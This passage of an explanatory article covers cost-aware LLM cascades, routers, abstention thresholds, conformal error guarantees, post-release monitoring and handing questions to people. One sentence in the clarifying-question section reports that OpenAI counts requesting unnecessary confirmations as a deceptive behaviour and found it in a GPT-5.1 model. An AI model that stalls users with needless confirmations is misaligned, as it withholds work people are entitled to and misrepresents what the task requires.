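The fall in the average error rate, from 13.7 to 13.0 percent, also looks better than it is. If that rate is a share of all questions, as in the loss formula, the system made 7 fewer errors per 1,000 questions but abstained 41 more times, withholding about 34 answers that would have been right. A service should accept that only if model calls are expensive or abstaining does its users little harm. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the gains were concentrated where cost mattered and the penalty for abstaining was low to moderate.

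The 2024 paper had already tested a chain in which each model could accept, delegate or reject a question. With Llama 3 8B, 70B and 405B, the chain cut the 405B model's error rate on MMLU by 30 percent while abstaining on 20 percent of questions. If that rate is a share of answered questions only, the chain removed 44 percent of all errors. The paper's own formula, however, counts errors as a share of all questions, so abstaining on a random 20 percent would by itself cut the rate by 20 percent.

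Zellinger and Thomson also tested early abstention separately in a chain of the 8B and 70B models, where it lowered cost by 7 percent and delay by 6 percent. Their three-model chain matched the 405B model's trade-off between errors and abstention for less than $3 per million tokens, compared with $5 for that model alone.

The models in both studies date from 2024, and later work has mostly tested different designs. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), for instance, abstaining means handing the question to a person. According to that paper, some prices lead to trivial solutions, in which the system uses only the cheapest model or only the most accurate one.

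### Newer cascades and the limits of escalation

Recent results confirm that using a confidence score to decide which questions need a stronger model can save money. In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) combined Llama 8B and 70B models. On MMLU, the pair used 36 percent less compute than the 70B model alone, with an accuracy of 83.2 percent compared with 83.6 percent. Adding a 3B model in front saved more compute but lowered accuracy to 81.5 percent, possibly because the smallest model was overconfident and answered questions that should have gone to a larger one.

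On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8B and 70B pair saved only 4 percent. The classifier that estimated whether the 8B model could answer correctly let it answer just 21 of the 448 questions, and it got 14 of those right. The 70B model had to answer every question it received, so the pair got 48 percent of the questions wrong. A cascade that can't abstain offers little protection against wrong answers on a test like this, even if it correctly sends nearly every question to the larger model.

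Adding more models beyond two doesn't help much either. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them with nine confidence scores on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

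To find out why, Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9, well above the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real first-model scores. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. When they also reflected how hard the question was for the other models, the gains disappeared, even though the AUROC was the same. A cascade that uses such scores to decide when to escalate passes on many questions that later models also get wrong. The scores could still be a good guide to when to abstain early, which these experiments didn't include.

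Cascades also work for models that judge other models' answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), starting with a decision model saved more than half the cost of the best language-model judge on most test sets, but added little accuracy. A cascade doesn't need two separately trained models. In *Large Decision Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a model choose a label in a single pass and used step-by-step reasoning only when its top two options had close scores. On development data, this kept a median of 92 percent of the accuracy gained by always reasoning, while generating 27 to 58 percent as many tokens.

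### When a weak model stops a question that a strong one could answer

The main danger of early abstention is stopping on a question that a larger model could have answered, as happens with 15 questions in the example. If a small model is equally unsure about Kalai's dissertation title and one that the large model knows, the cascade withholds an answer to the second that it could have given. The user sees the same message in both cases and can't tell that a better model was available.

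How often this happens depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the decision model JEV made 75 errors on JudgeBench, a test of judging answers, and that GPT-6 made only 15 of the same errors. A cascade that abstained on all 75 would have turned away 60 questions that GPT-6 gets right. Passing all 75 to GPT-6 would have been much better, although it would not have fixed the 15 shared errors.

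A confidence score from the small model can't settle this alone. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that passing a question on is worthwhile only if

P(second model right) − P(first model right) > c

where c is the cost of calling the second model, measured in units of accuracy. The first model's confidence is enough if the second model is about equally likely to be right on every question. It can mislead if the second model is a specialist, if the reference labels contain many errors, or if new questions differ from those used for training. The researchers got better results in these cases by training a small extra model to estimate how the two models compare.

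Early abstention depends even more on the large model's chance of being right. If the large model can search the web, for example, a small model's ignorance of a dissertation title is only weak evidence that the large model will fail too. An operator can check the risk by sending a random sample of early abstentions to the large model and grading its answers. At $0.10 per call, a sample of 200 costs $20. The check is worth repeating after the large model is replaced, because a better one may answer questions on which the old one would have abstained.

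### Choosing between a cascade and a router

A cascade pays twice for every question it passes on. Let a be the share of questions on which it accepts the first model's answer, r the share on which it abstains at that point, and c_1 and c_2 the two models' fees. Then

average cost = c_1 + (1 − a − r)·c_2

A two-model cascade costs less than always calling the second model if a + r, the share of questions that stop at the first model, is greater than c_1/c_2, the ratio of the first model's cost to the second's. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* derives this condition for cascades without early abstention. If the models cost $0.01 and $0.10, more than 10 percent of questions have to stop at the first model.

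Paying for two models on the same question adds little to the average cost when the first is much cheaper than the second. If 60 percent of questions stop at a $0.01 model and the rest go on to a $0.10 model, the cascade costs $0.050 per question on average, compared with $0.046 for a router that splits them the same way and costs nothing to run. If the first model costs $0.05 instead, the averages are $0.090 and $0.070.

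Once the first model has answered, its fee is already spent, so the cascade should continue only if the expected improvement is worth the next model's full fee, not just the difference between the two fees. *Smart Model Routing* warns that using the difference makes a cascade escalate too often.

Delay also adds up with each stage a question reaches. A cascade can be faster on average than the large model and still keep users waiting longest on hard questions, which it may never answer. Early abstention shortens some of those waits. The extra wait can also be tiny. In the *Large Decision Models* tests, a single pass by a 31B model took 41 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for reasoning.

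The cost of errors may matter more than the cost of models. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared a large reasoning model, Qwen3 235B, with cascades that tried a non-reasoning model first. On difficult mathematics questions, when delay cost nothing, the large model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. When each minute of delay cost $10, that threshold rose to $1,000 per error, because the smaller models were much faster.

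There was one exception. A cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model alone even when an error cost $10,000. The 405B model did worse than Llama 3.3 70B when used alone, but it was better at recognising its own mistakes, so accuracy is not enough to judge which model should go first. (It also graded the answers in this test, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate than they were.)

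A cascade's main advantage is that it can check an answer. Suppose two models each have an independent 50 percent chance of being right, and a perfect test shows when the first has failed. The cascade is then right 75 percent of the time, whereas a router that can't tell which model will succeed is right only 50 percent of the time. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) similarly concludes that routers need good estimates of answer quality before a model answers, while cascades need them afterwards.

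| Feature of the service | Favours a cascade | Favours a router |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Tests or a reliable score for each answer | No good way to judge an answer |
| Prices | A first model that costs far less than the next | Models with similar prices |
| Questions | Many that the first model can settle | Mostly hard ones |
| Models | The same skills at different levels | Specialists in different subjects |
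| Delay | Users who can wait for a second model | A strict time limit |

Some designs combine routing and cascading. Dekoninck and colleagues describe "cascade routing", which picks a model, checks its answer, and either stops or picks any other model, so it can skip models unlikely to help. It improved performance by up to 8 percent on RouterBench and 14 percent on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trained a cascade by trial and error and scored 68.8 percent on a mix of tasks, about one point more than the best router, but at a higher total cost.

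Other methods reduce the cost of running both models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) estimates from a small model's activations whether it will succeed, before it writes an answer. This matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.2 percent at 17 percent lower cost. The method in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) monitors token probabilities as the small model writes and can interrupt a failing answer to call a stronger model. A service could use the same signals to abstain, but it would have to check separately whether the stronger model was likely to fail too.

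## Checking that the error rate holds

The thresholds in a router or cascade are set using past data, so users may see a higher error rate than the designer expected. A low calibration error doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over past answers. The system needs to be tested on labelled questions that weren't used to build it, with a score that counts both errors and refusals.

### The risk-coverage curve

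Suppose an operator runs a system on 1,000 labelled questions and records an answer and a confidence score for each. Each confidence threshold gives a coverage (the share of questions answered) and a risk (the error rate among those answered). Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The table shows five points on an invented curve.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Total value if an error costs $2 | Total value if an error costs $10 |
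|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 30% | 2% | $212 | $164 |
| 0.85 | 500 | 20 | 50% | 4% | $390 | $230 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 56 | 70% | 8% | $502 | $54 |
| 0.50 | 850 | 119 | 85% | 14% | $478 | −$474 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 220 | 100% | 22% | $340 | −$1,420 |

The shape of the curve depends on the confidence score as well as the models. With a useless score, risk would stay near 22 percent at every threshold. A perfect score would rank all 780 right answers first, so risk would be zero up to 78 percent coverage. The curves of two systems can cross, so the relevant comparison is at the service's intended coverage.

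### Why one rate is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is highest at a threshold of 0, so a developer who targets only accuracy would switch abstention off. Risk has the opposite flaw, because a system can lower it by answering only the easiest questions. The abstention rate is no better, because declining 300 questions at random gives the same rate as the 0.70 threshold but leaves risk at about 22 percent instead of 8.

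The last two columns of the table avoid this by charging for every outcome. They use the earlier prices of $1 for a right answer and $0.10 for an abstention, and leave out model fees:

total value = right answers × V − wrong answers × W − abstentions × A

Declining every question would score −$100. The best of the five thresholds is 0.70 if an error costs $2 and 0.85 if it costs $10. Kalai and colleagues propose confidence-target scoring, which is the same rule with no penalty for declining. They want each question to state its penalty for errors, because no single model is best when the penalty is unstated. Asking the questions again with different penalties also shows whether a model adjusts how often it answers.

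Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, report a case where accuracy alone is misleading. They limited Qwen3-8B to about 4,000 tokens per mathematics problem. It usually ran out before answering, and got 7.6 percent of the problems right and 0.4 percent wrong. Forcing it to stop reasoning and answer within the limit raised the share it got right to 28.6 percent and the share it got wrong to 10.6 percent. Accuracy nearly quadrupled, but if an unanswered problem counts as neutral, the change is worth making only when a wrong answer does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

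### Errors among answers or among all questions

Some papers divide the errors by all questions instead of by the answered ones. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cascade stage that accepts 10 answers out of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20 percent among answered questions and 2 percent among all questions. Dividing by all questions helps show which stage is causing errors, because the rates for separate stages add up to the cascade's total. But someone who has just received an answer needs the error rate among answered questions.

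The error rate among the answers a method gives can be much higher than its error rate among all problems. On a second set of mathematics problems, Chen and Li set a limit of 6.5 percent wrong answers among all problems. Their method met the limit, cutting wrong answers from 30.3 to 5.8 percent. But it answered only 16.7 percent of the problems correctly, so about 26 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

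The definition of an error rate can also leave some answers out. When no stage in Sun and colleagues' cascade accepts an answer, the cascade returns the one with the highest confidence among those already generated, and their risk measure counts it as zero error. One variant of their system had a measured risk of 9.3 percent on MMLU, although 13.3 percent of its final answers were wrong. An operator should count every answer that reaches a user.

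### Certifying an error rate from a sample

At the 0.95 threshold, the system in the example got 6 of 300 answers wrong, or 2 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. The Clopper-Pearson bound answers this by finding the highest true rate r at which a sample this good would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

P(6 or fewer errors in 300 answers, if the true rate is r) = 0.05

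The solution is r ≈ 0.039, so the operator can state with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is at most 3.9 percent. This meets a 5 percent limit but not a 3 percent one. At the 0.85 threshold, the observed error rate is 4 percent, but the bound is about 5.8 percent, so that threshold does not meet the 5 percent limit.

Even if a sample contains no errors, certifying a 5 percent limit on the error rate takes at least 59 answers, and a 2 percent limit takes at least 149. Only answered questions count, so a system that answers 30 percent of its questions needs 1,000 labelled questions to produce 300 answers. Near-copies of a question don't count as separate evidence, so Chen and Li group related problems into families and treat each family as one unit.

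Some limits are out of reach without heavy abstention, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a quick way to check. If the system would get a share μ of all questions wrong, and the limit on risk is α, then

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This is the best case, in which the system declines only questions it would have got wrong. In the example, where μ is 0.22 and α is 0.05, the minimum is 18 percent. The certified threshold declines 70 percent, because the confidence score is imperfect and the sample is small. On Brick's test set, all three models failed on the same 16.75 percent of the questions, so even a router that always found a model able to answer when there was one would have to decline at least 12 percent to meet the same limit.

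### Trying several thresholds on the same sample

The 3.9 percent bound assumes that the operator chose the 0.95 threshold before seeing the sample. An operator might instead try ten thresholds and keep the lowest one that passes. Even if all ten are too risky, each has up to a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, the allowed chance for each falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The upper bound on the error rate for 6 errors in 300 answers then rises from 3.9 to 5.1 percent, and the system no longer meets the 5 percent limit. Chen and Li note that with ten thresholds, certifying a 10 percent limit with 90 percent confidence takes 44 answers without an error. With one threshold it would take 22.

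In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a less demanding method. They test thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5 percent, because the procedure can go wrong only if the first threshold that is truly too risky passes. In the example, 0.95 passes and 0.85 fails, so the system uses 0.95. The first threshold shouldn't be so high that it leaves fewer than 59 answers, because it would then fail a 5 percent limit even without errors.

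An operator with plenty of labelled data can also choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it once on another. Sun and colleagues do this, using separate data to build candidate settings, to choose one and to certify it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a guarantee from ranks alone, so it works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a service has 99 labelled multiple-choice questions. It scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99 old scores. More generally, for n labelled questions and a miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in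 place

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The service doesn't know the right option for the new question, so it keeps every option whose score would be within the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.80, it keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 leave one option, while 0.45, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.08 leave two. The resulting set contains the right option at least 90 percent of the time. (Conformal papers call this figure "coverage", which is not the share of questions answered.)

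If the model's supplier hides the probabilities, repeated samples can replace them. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) draw 16 answers and use the share of answers for each option.

A set with one option suggests that the model's confidence is fairly high, so a system can answer in those cases and escalate or abstain otherwise. But the 90 percent applies to all questions together, not to those with one-option sets alone. If 400 of 1,000 questions get a one-option set, and all 100 misses are among them, a quarter of the system's answers are wrong.

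### Four ways to use these guarantees

*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal sets to choose between two models. An ordinary model answers a question if its conformal set has only one option, and a slower reasoning model answers the rest. With two 14B models, this used 21.7 percent fewer tokens on a logic test than the reasoning model alone, at almost the same accuracy (59.5 percent compared with 59.9). On GPQA, it used 7.9 percent fewer tokens and got 44.7 percent of the answers right. The router can't decline to answer. It also picks whichever value of α best spreads out the set sizes on the test questions, rather than using α as an error limit.

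Dou and colleagues build a cascade from such sets and prove a limit on its errors. With K models and a miss rate of α at each, the cascade accepts a wrong answer from a one-option set on at most K·α of all questions. To guarantee a limit of 5 percent, a two-model cascade therefore needs a miss rate of 2.5 percent at each stage. If the last model's set still has several options, the cascade returns the most frequent one, without any guarantee.

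Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use the Clopper-Pearson bound in a router that chooses between models before running them. A small classifier estimates from the question whether the cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, is safe to use instead of GPT-4. On school mathematics, with a limit of 30 percent "violations", the router sent 36.7 percent of questions to the cheap model, with a violation rate of 28.0 percent. A threshold tuned on a validation set without a bound sent 59.6 percent to the cheap model, but its violation rate was 31.7 percent, above the limit.

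A violation is a question that the cheap model gets wrong and GPT-4 gets right. If both fail, the question counts as safe. That makes sense for checking whether routing to the cheap model lowers accuracy, but a pool in which both models failed every question would have a violation rate of zero. Their search also takes the lowest threshold that passes, without correcting for the number of thresholds tried. They justify this by showing that violations fell almost steadily as the threshold rose, but testing from the strictest threshold down would be safer.

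In *Trust or Escalate*, language models judge which of two texts is better, and the guarantee is about how often their judgments agree with the majority of human annotators. The cheapest judge goes first. To estimate its confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt it up to five times, each time with examples of different annotators' choices, and average the results. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to the next judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

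They calibrate each judge only on the comparisons that earlier judges passed on, and divide the allowed chance of failure equally among the judges. The error rate of the whole chain is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. In one test on summaries, they required 90 percent agreement with people and allowed a 10 percent chance of missing that target. The chain met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data and judged 55.7 percent of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged alone, with a threshold based on the observed agreement and no allowance for chance, it met the target in only 47.5 percent of splits, while judging almost the same share of comparisons.

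| Method | What the guarantee limits | What happens when every model would fail |
|---|---|---|
| CP-Router | How often the cheap model's set misses the right option | One of the two models answers anyway |
| Conformal Cascade | Wrong answers accepted from one-option sets | One of the models answers anyway |
| Uddin and Bauer's router | Kept questions that only the expensive model gets right | It counts as safe |
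| Trust or Escalate | Disagreement with people among the comparisons judged | The system abstains if no judge is confident |

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees are averages over the questions in the sample. Suppose 30 of the 300 answers in the example concerned medicine and included five of the six errors. The overall error rate is still 2 percent, but the rate for medicine is 17 percent, with an upper bound of about 32 percent. Dou and colleagues point out that a conformal guarantee for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions. An operator can get a guarantee for each topic, but only by collecting a sample for each. Certifying a 5 percent limit for ten topics at once, with the Bonferroni correction, requires at least 104 error-free answers per topic.

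Some guarantees also hold only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so the error rate at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. Conformal risk control, the method Chen and Li use, gives this kind of guarantee. With 300 labelled questions and a limit of 6.5 percent, it lets through at most 18 wrong answers, which keeps the expected error rate at or below 19/301, or 6.3 percent. In Chen and Li's tests, the error rate exceeded the limit in eight of 36 settings. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives a stronger guarantee, that a particular threshold will meet the limit with 95 percent confidence, but it needs more data.

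A small conformal set also doesn't show that a question contains enough information to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed essential details from medical exam questions. This enlarged the sets much less than adding an option to abstain did.

The guarantees apply only if new questions resemble the labelled ones, which is their most serious limitation. When Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 exceeded a 10 percent limit. The new tasks were much harder, with base error rates of at least 40 percent. Continually adjusting the threshold as results came in helped when questions changed gradually, but it also failed on 14 of the 16. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues' router caught only 2.8 percent of impossible requests from an unfamiliar source.

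Milder changes can do less harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on the outputs of some chatbots and tested them on others, the chain still met its target in more than 90 percent of runs. Recalibrating with new labels can also improve a threshold. In one of Chen and Li's tests, a threshold calibrated on the first set of mathematics problems accepted every completed answer on the second, and 12.8 percent of all questions got a wrong answer. Recalibrating on 300 problems from the second set cut this to 5.8 percent, without retraining the model.

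### Monitoring after release

A live service has no list of correct answers to check against, so someone has to grade a random sample of its answers. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a user who asks for a dissertation title usually can't tell when it is wrong. A language model can do some of the grading, but people should recheck part of its work. If the model misses a third of the errors, six recorded errors mean there were actually about nine.

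For a 5 percent limit and 300 graded answers a month, the operator could use these rules:

| Errors in 300 | What they indicate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The upper bound is below 5 percent | Continue |
| 9 to 22 | The sample doesn't settle it | Grade more answers |
| 23 or more | The true rate is very probably above 5 percent | Raise the threshold and look for the cause |

The middle band prevents false alarms. A service with a true error rate of 2 percent would still have nine or more errors in about 15 percent of its samples. Anyone who grades more answers after an unclear result should widen the bound, for the same reason as someone who tries several thresholds.

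The operator should also audit a sample of declined questions, as described earlier for early abstentions, to see how many good answers the service is withholding. The audit also matters for safety. Kotte proves that if the questions can change in any way, a system that receives the right answers only for questions it answered can't guarantee its error rate unless it stops answering, because it can detect a change only by making mistakes. A monitor that also received the right answers for declined questions stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers, and on easier tasks it still answered 65 to 97 percent of questions.

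The operator needs to recalibrate after any change to a model, prompt, confidence score or retrieval source, even if the model's name stays the same. This can be done by running the stored labelled questions through the new version, which costs only the model fees. But adjusting a system until it passes on the same questions makes the result meaningless, so the operator should keep part of the labelled data unused until the final check. Recording the model version and threshold with each answer lets the operator trace a rise in errors to a particular change.

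Checking the error rate for each topic and user group requires deliberate sampling. If 2 percent of questions are in Portuguese, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them, too few to reveal anything but a very high error rate. The operator can instead draw 100 questions from each important group and weight the results by each group's share of traffic to get the overall rate. The abstention rate also needs to be broken down by group, because a service can meet its error limit in every language while declining far more questions in some than in others.

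## What to do with a question that no model can be trusted to answer

A well-tested threshold determines when a system should stop relying on its models. The user still needs a response, and a confidence of 0.3 isn't enough to choose one, because it can have several causes. The user may have left out a fact, such as the dog's weight in the question about prednisone, or the question may be ambiguous. It may also be clear but too hard for the models in the pool, as with the dissertation title, or nobody may know the answer, as with the Alderport mural.

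The table pairs each cause with an action. It splits missing information into two kinds, because the user knows some of it and some is in a document.

| Cause of the doubt | If an error does little harm | If an error does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information that the user has | State an assumption and answer | Ask, and wait for the reply |
| Missing information that a document has | Search, then answer and name the source | Search, and hand over to a person if the source doesn't settle it |
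| Ambiguity | Answer the likeliest reading and say which it is | Ask which reading the user means |
| Difficulty | Show the strongest model's attempt, marked as doubtful, if the user can check it | Hand over to a qualified person, or abstain if there is none |
| No known answer | Abstain, but give any part that has support | Abstain, and don't spend staff time |

The system can often find the cause with one more call to a cheap model, asking it to list the possible readings of the question and answer each one. If the answers agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter. If an answer contains a placeholder, such as a dose "per kilogram", the question is missing information, in this case the patient's weight. It is harder to tell a difficult question from one with no known answer, since models tend to give scattered answers to both. A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no known answer,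 but not proof.

### The strongest model's attempt, with a warning

A warning doesn't make an answer any more likely to be right. It can only lower the cost of an error, by prompting the user to check before acting. At the earlier prices, the most expensive model's fee equals the cost of abstaining, so its attempt is worth showing only if

p·V > (1 − p)·W

For the hopeless question, where p is 0.08 and a right answer is worth $1, the warning would have to reduce the cost of an error from $2 to less than $0.09. If p were 0.5, it would only have to reduce the cost to less than $1.

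Warnings therefore suit questions that a model has a moderate chance of answering correctly and whose answers are easy to check. A programmer can run a doubtful function against a few tests in a minute. Checking a doubtful dissertation title means looking it up, which produces the right title anyway, so the model's attempt saves no work. Even when a warning is appropriate, it helps only if people act on it. A service can also make its warnings useless by attaching the same one to every answer, because an answer with 0.5 confidence then looks just like one with 0.95.

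### More computation or a search for evidence

Running a model again is worth the money if it sometimes gets the question right and a test can detect when it does. Suppose each try is independent and a perfect test ends the run at the first success. If the cheapest model costs $0.001 per try and has a 0.05 chance of being right each time, up to ten tries succeed 40 percent of the time and cost less than a cent on average. Up to ten tries by the most expensive model succeed 57 percent of the time but cost about $0.71 on average. The cheap model is a much better buy, contrary to the usual advice to send hard questions to the strongest model.

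Neither condition holds for the dissertation question. A model that never learned the title won't find it by trying ten times, and there is no test to run on its answers. Longer reasoning can even hurt, since some of the models described earlier became less likely to admit ignorance when they reasoned more.

A search can supply information the model lacks. *Talk to Right Specialists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the model Qwen-Plus with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised accuracy from 54.6 to 76.6 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and from 33.9 to 46.4 percent on MuSiQue, a harder set of the same kind. Even with the documents, the model got more than half of the MuSiQue questions wrong.

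Searching every source can produce less accurate answers than searching none. Wu and colleagues also divided the documents among specialised agents. When an ideal router queried only the relevant agents, accuracy on a set of simpler questions was 83.0 percent and an answer took 13 seconds. When the system queried every agent, accuracy fell to 67.8 percent and the time rose to 73 seconds. The same model scored 74.6 percent without any documents. Irrelevant replies made the context long and noisy, and the model missed the relevant evidence.

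After a search, the system should estimate its confidence again and apply the threshold to the new answer.

### A partial answer

Sometimes only part of an answer is doubtful. Suppose a reply contains five claims, with independent chances of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60 of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.38, below the 0.63 threshold from the earlier example. Without the last two claims, the chance rises to 0.90, so the system can give the shorter reply. This takes no extra model call if the system already has a score for each claim.

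This works well for the supplier's return policy. The service can report the deadline for unopened goods, which the policy states, and add that it found nothing about opened ones. It can give the dog's owner the dose per kilogram and explain that the total depends on the dog's weight. It can say little about the dissertation, since the models also invented the year.

Dropping the doubtful claims without saying so can mislead the user. A customer who reads only about unopened goods may assume the same deadline covers everything. The system has to tell the user what is missing, and it should decline to answer if the user can't act without the missing part.

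### A clarifying question

A clarifying question is worth asking if the user probably knows the missing detail and different replies would lead to different answers. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, the model is right 95 percent of the time when it knows which one the user meant, and a wrong guess at the reading always gives a wrong answer. Answering at once is then right 47.5 percent of the time, with an expected value of about −$0.57 at the earlier prices. If a question costs the user $0.05 of effort, asking first raises the expected value to $0.80.

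Asking the user too many questions is also a fault. OpenAI counts "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviours. It found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking and later tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for it.

Even useful questions have a less obvious drawback, because people check the answer less carefully afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a free choice. For example, one part of the lock decision required installation within a week but let people choose whether to install it themselves or have someone do it.

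Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The other half got a recommendation straight away. In both groups, one of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each failed to meet one. In the lock example, the flawed recommendation was for a lock that the buyer could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

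| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad recommendations by nearly the same amount, so people became no better at telling them apart. People also reported more satisfaction and less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

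Most of the extra flawed recommendations that participants accepted had the flaw in a part that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60 percent of recommendations with the flaw in such a part and 43 percent of those with the flaw elsewhere. They also named the flaw less often when the assistant had asked about that part, in 23 percent of cases compared with 37 percent.

Zheng and colleagues can't say whether this comes from the exchange itself or from the recommendation matching the stated preference, because their design changed both at once. The participants also had nothing personal at stake, so they may have checked less than someone spending their own money. The result still matters for a system that asks questions when it is uncertain, because the user's reply settles one uncertainty and the user may then worry less about the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that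 the system run extra checks on the parts it asked about. It could also show which requirements it checked and, for a consequential choice, ask the user to compare the plan with them.

### Handing the question to a person

Learning to defer, the method that Madras and colleagues introduced, chooses between a model and a person by comparing their expected errors on the question at hand. For each question, the loss is

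loss = (1 − s)·ℓ(model's answer) + s·[ℓ(person's answer) + γ]

Here s is 1 if the system hands the question to a person and 0 if it keeps it, ℓ is the loss from an error, and γ is an extra penalty for using the person. The system learns to set s to 1 where the person's expected loss plus γ is below the model's expected loss. If the model has a 0.40 chance of error, the person has a 0.15 chance and γ is 0.10, the question goes to the person. If the person's chance of error is 0.35 instead, the model keeps the question, even though its own chance of error is still 0.40. Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets the model specialize in the questions it will keep.

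This loss assumes that somebody always answers. A service that can also abstain has to compare the values of using a model, handing the question to a person, and abstaining. Suppose a member of staff is right 95 percent of the time and costs $2.50 per question (five minutes at $30 an hour). If an error costs $2 and abstaining costs $0.10, a right answer must be worth more than about $2.63 before handing over beats abstaining. A higher error cost rules out the doubtful model, but it also favors abstaining over the person, who is sometimes wrong. Handing over is justified when the answer is valuable enough, or when going without one does enough harm.

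Staff time is also limited. Two people who each spend six hours a day on questions, at five minutes per question, can handle 144 a day. If 200 questions a day fail the threshold, the queue grows by 56 a day unless the service handles the rest some other way. The service should rank questions by how much a person would improve the outcome. Ranking them by the model's confidence, lowest first, fills the queue with questions like the Alderport mural, which the staff will also fail to answer. Stricter checks on the model add to the staff's load, as in Demir's legal test.

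People also make mistakes, and probably more often on these questions than on their usual work, because the system has already removed the easy ones. A doctor who is right on 95 percent of all cases may be right on far fewer of the deferred ones. The operator therefore needs to measure the staff's accuracy on deferred questions by having a second person grade a sample. Without this grading, the operator could miss that a third of the staff's errors come from one topic that nobody on the team understands.

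### Deferral in breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research tested the idea on large medical datasets with CoDoC, a system they developed to decide whether to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image or leave the case to clinicians. CoDoC needs only three things from each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It learns from these at which scores the AI is more reliable than the clinicians, then applies the result to new cases without processing the image.

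In the UK breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitration process settles disagreements. On data from that programme, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than this procedure at the same rate of missed cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. For tuberculosis, CoDoC cut false positives by 5 to 15 percent at the same rate of missed cases when paired with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

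Those results come from past cases with known outcomes, and Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as "hypothetical". In a working clinic, readers who see only deferred images would have a harder and less varied set than the one the system used to learn how accurate they are. Because the result for tuberculosis was mixed, a hospital would also have to test the method with its own supplier's AI.

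Other researchers have since applied deferral to language models, as in the 2025 cascade described earlier, which passes a question to a person only as a last resort. In some later medical work, the doctor and the AI instead work on the same case. This risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A service that hands a person both the question and the model's doubtful answer runs the same risk, so it may be better to show the model's answer only after the person has given their own.

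### Plain abstention

Abstaining is right when no known answer exists, or when an error would do serious harm and nobody qualified is available. Its main drawback is that it withholds some good answers, and the audit of declined questions described earlier can estimate how many.

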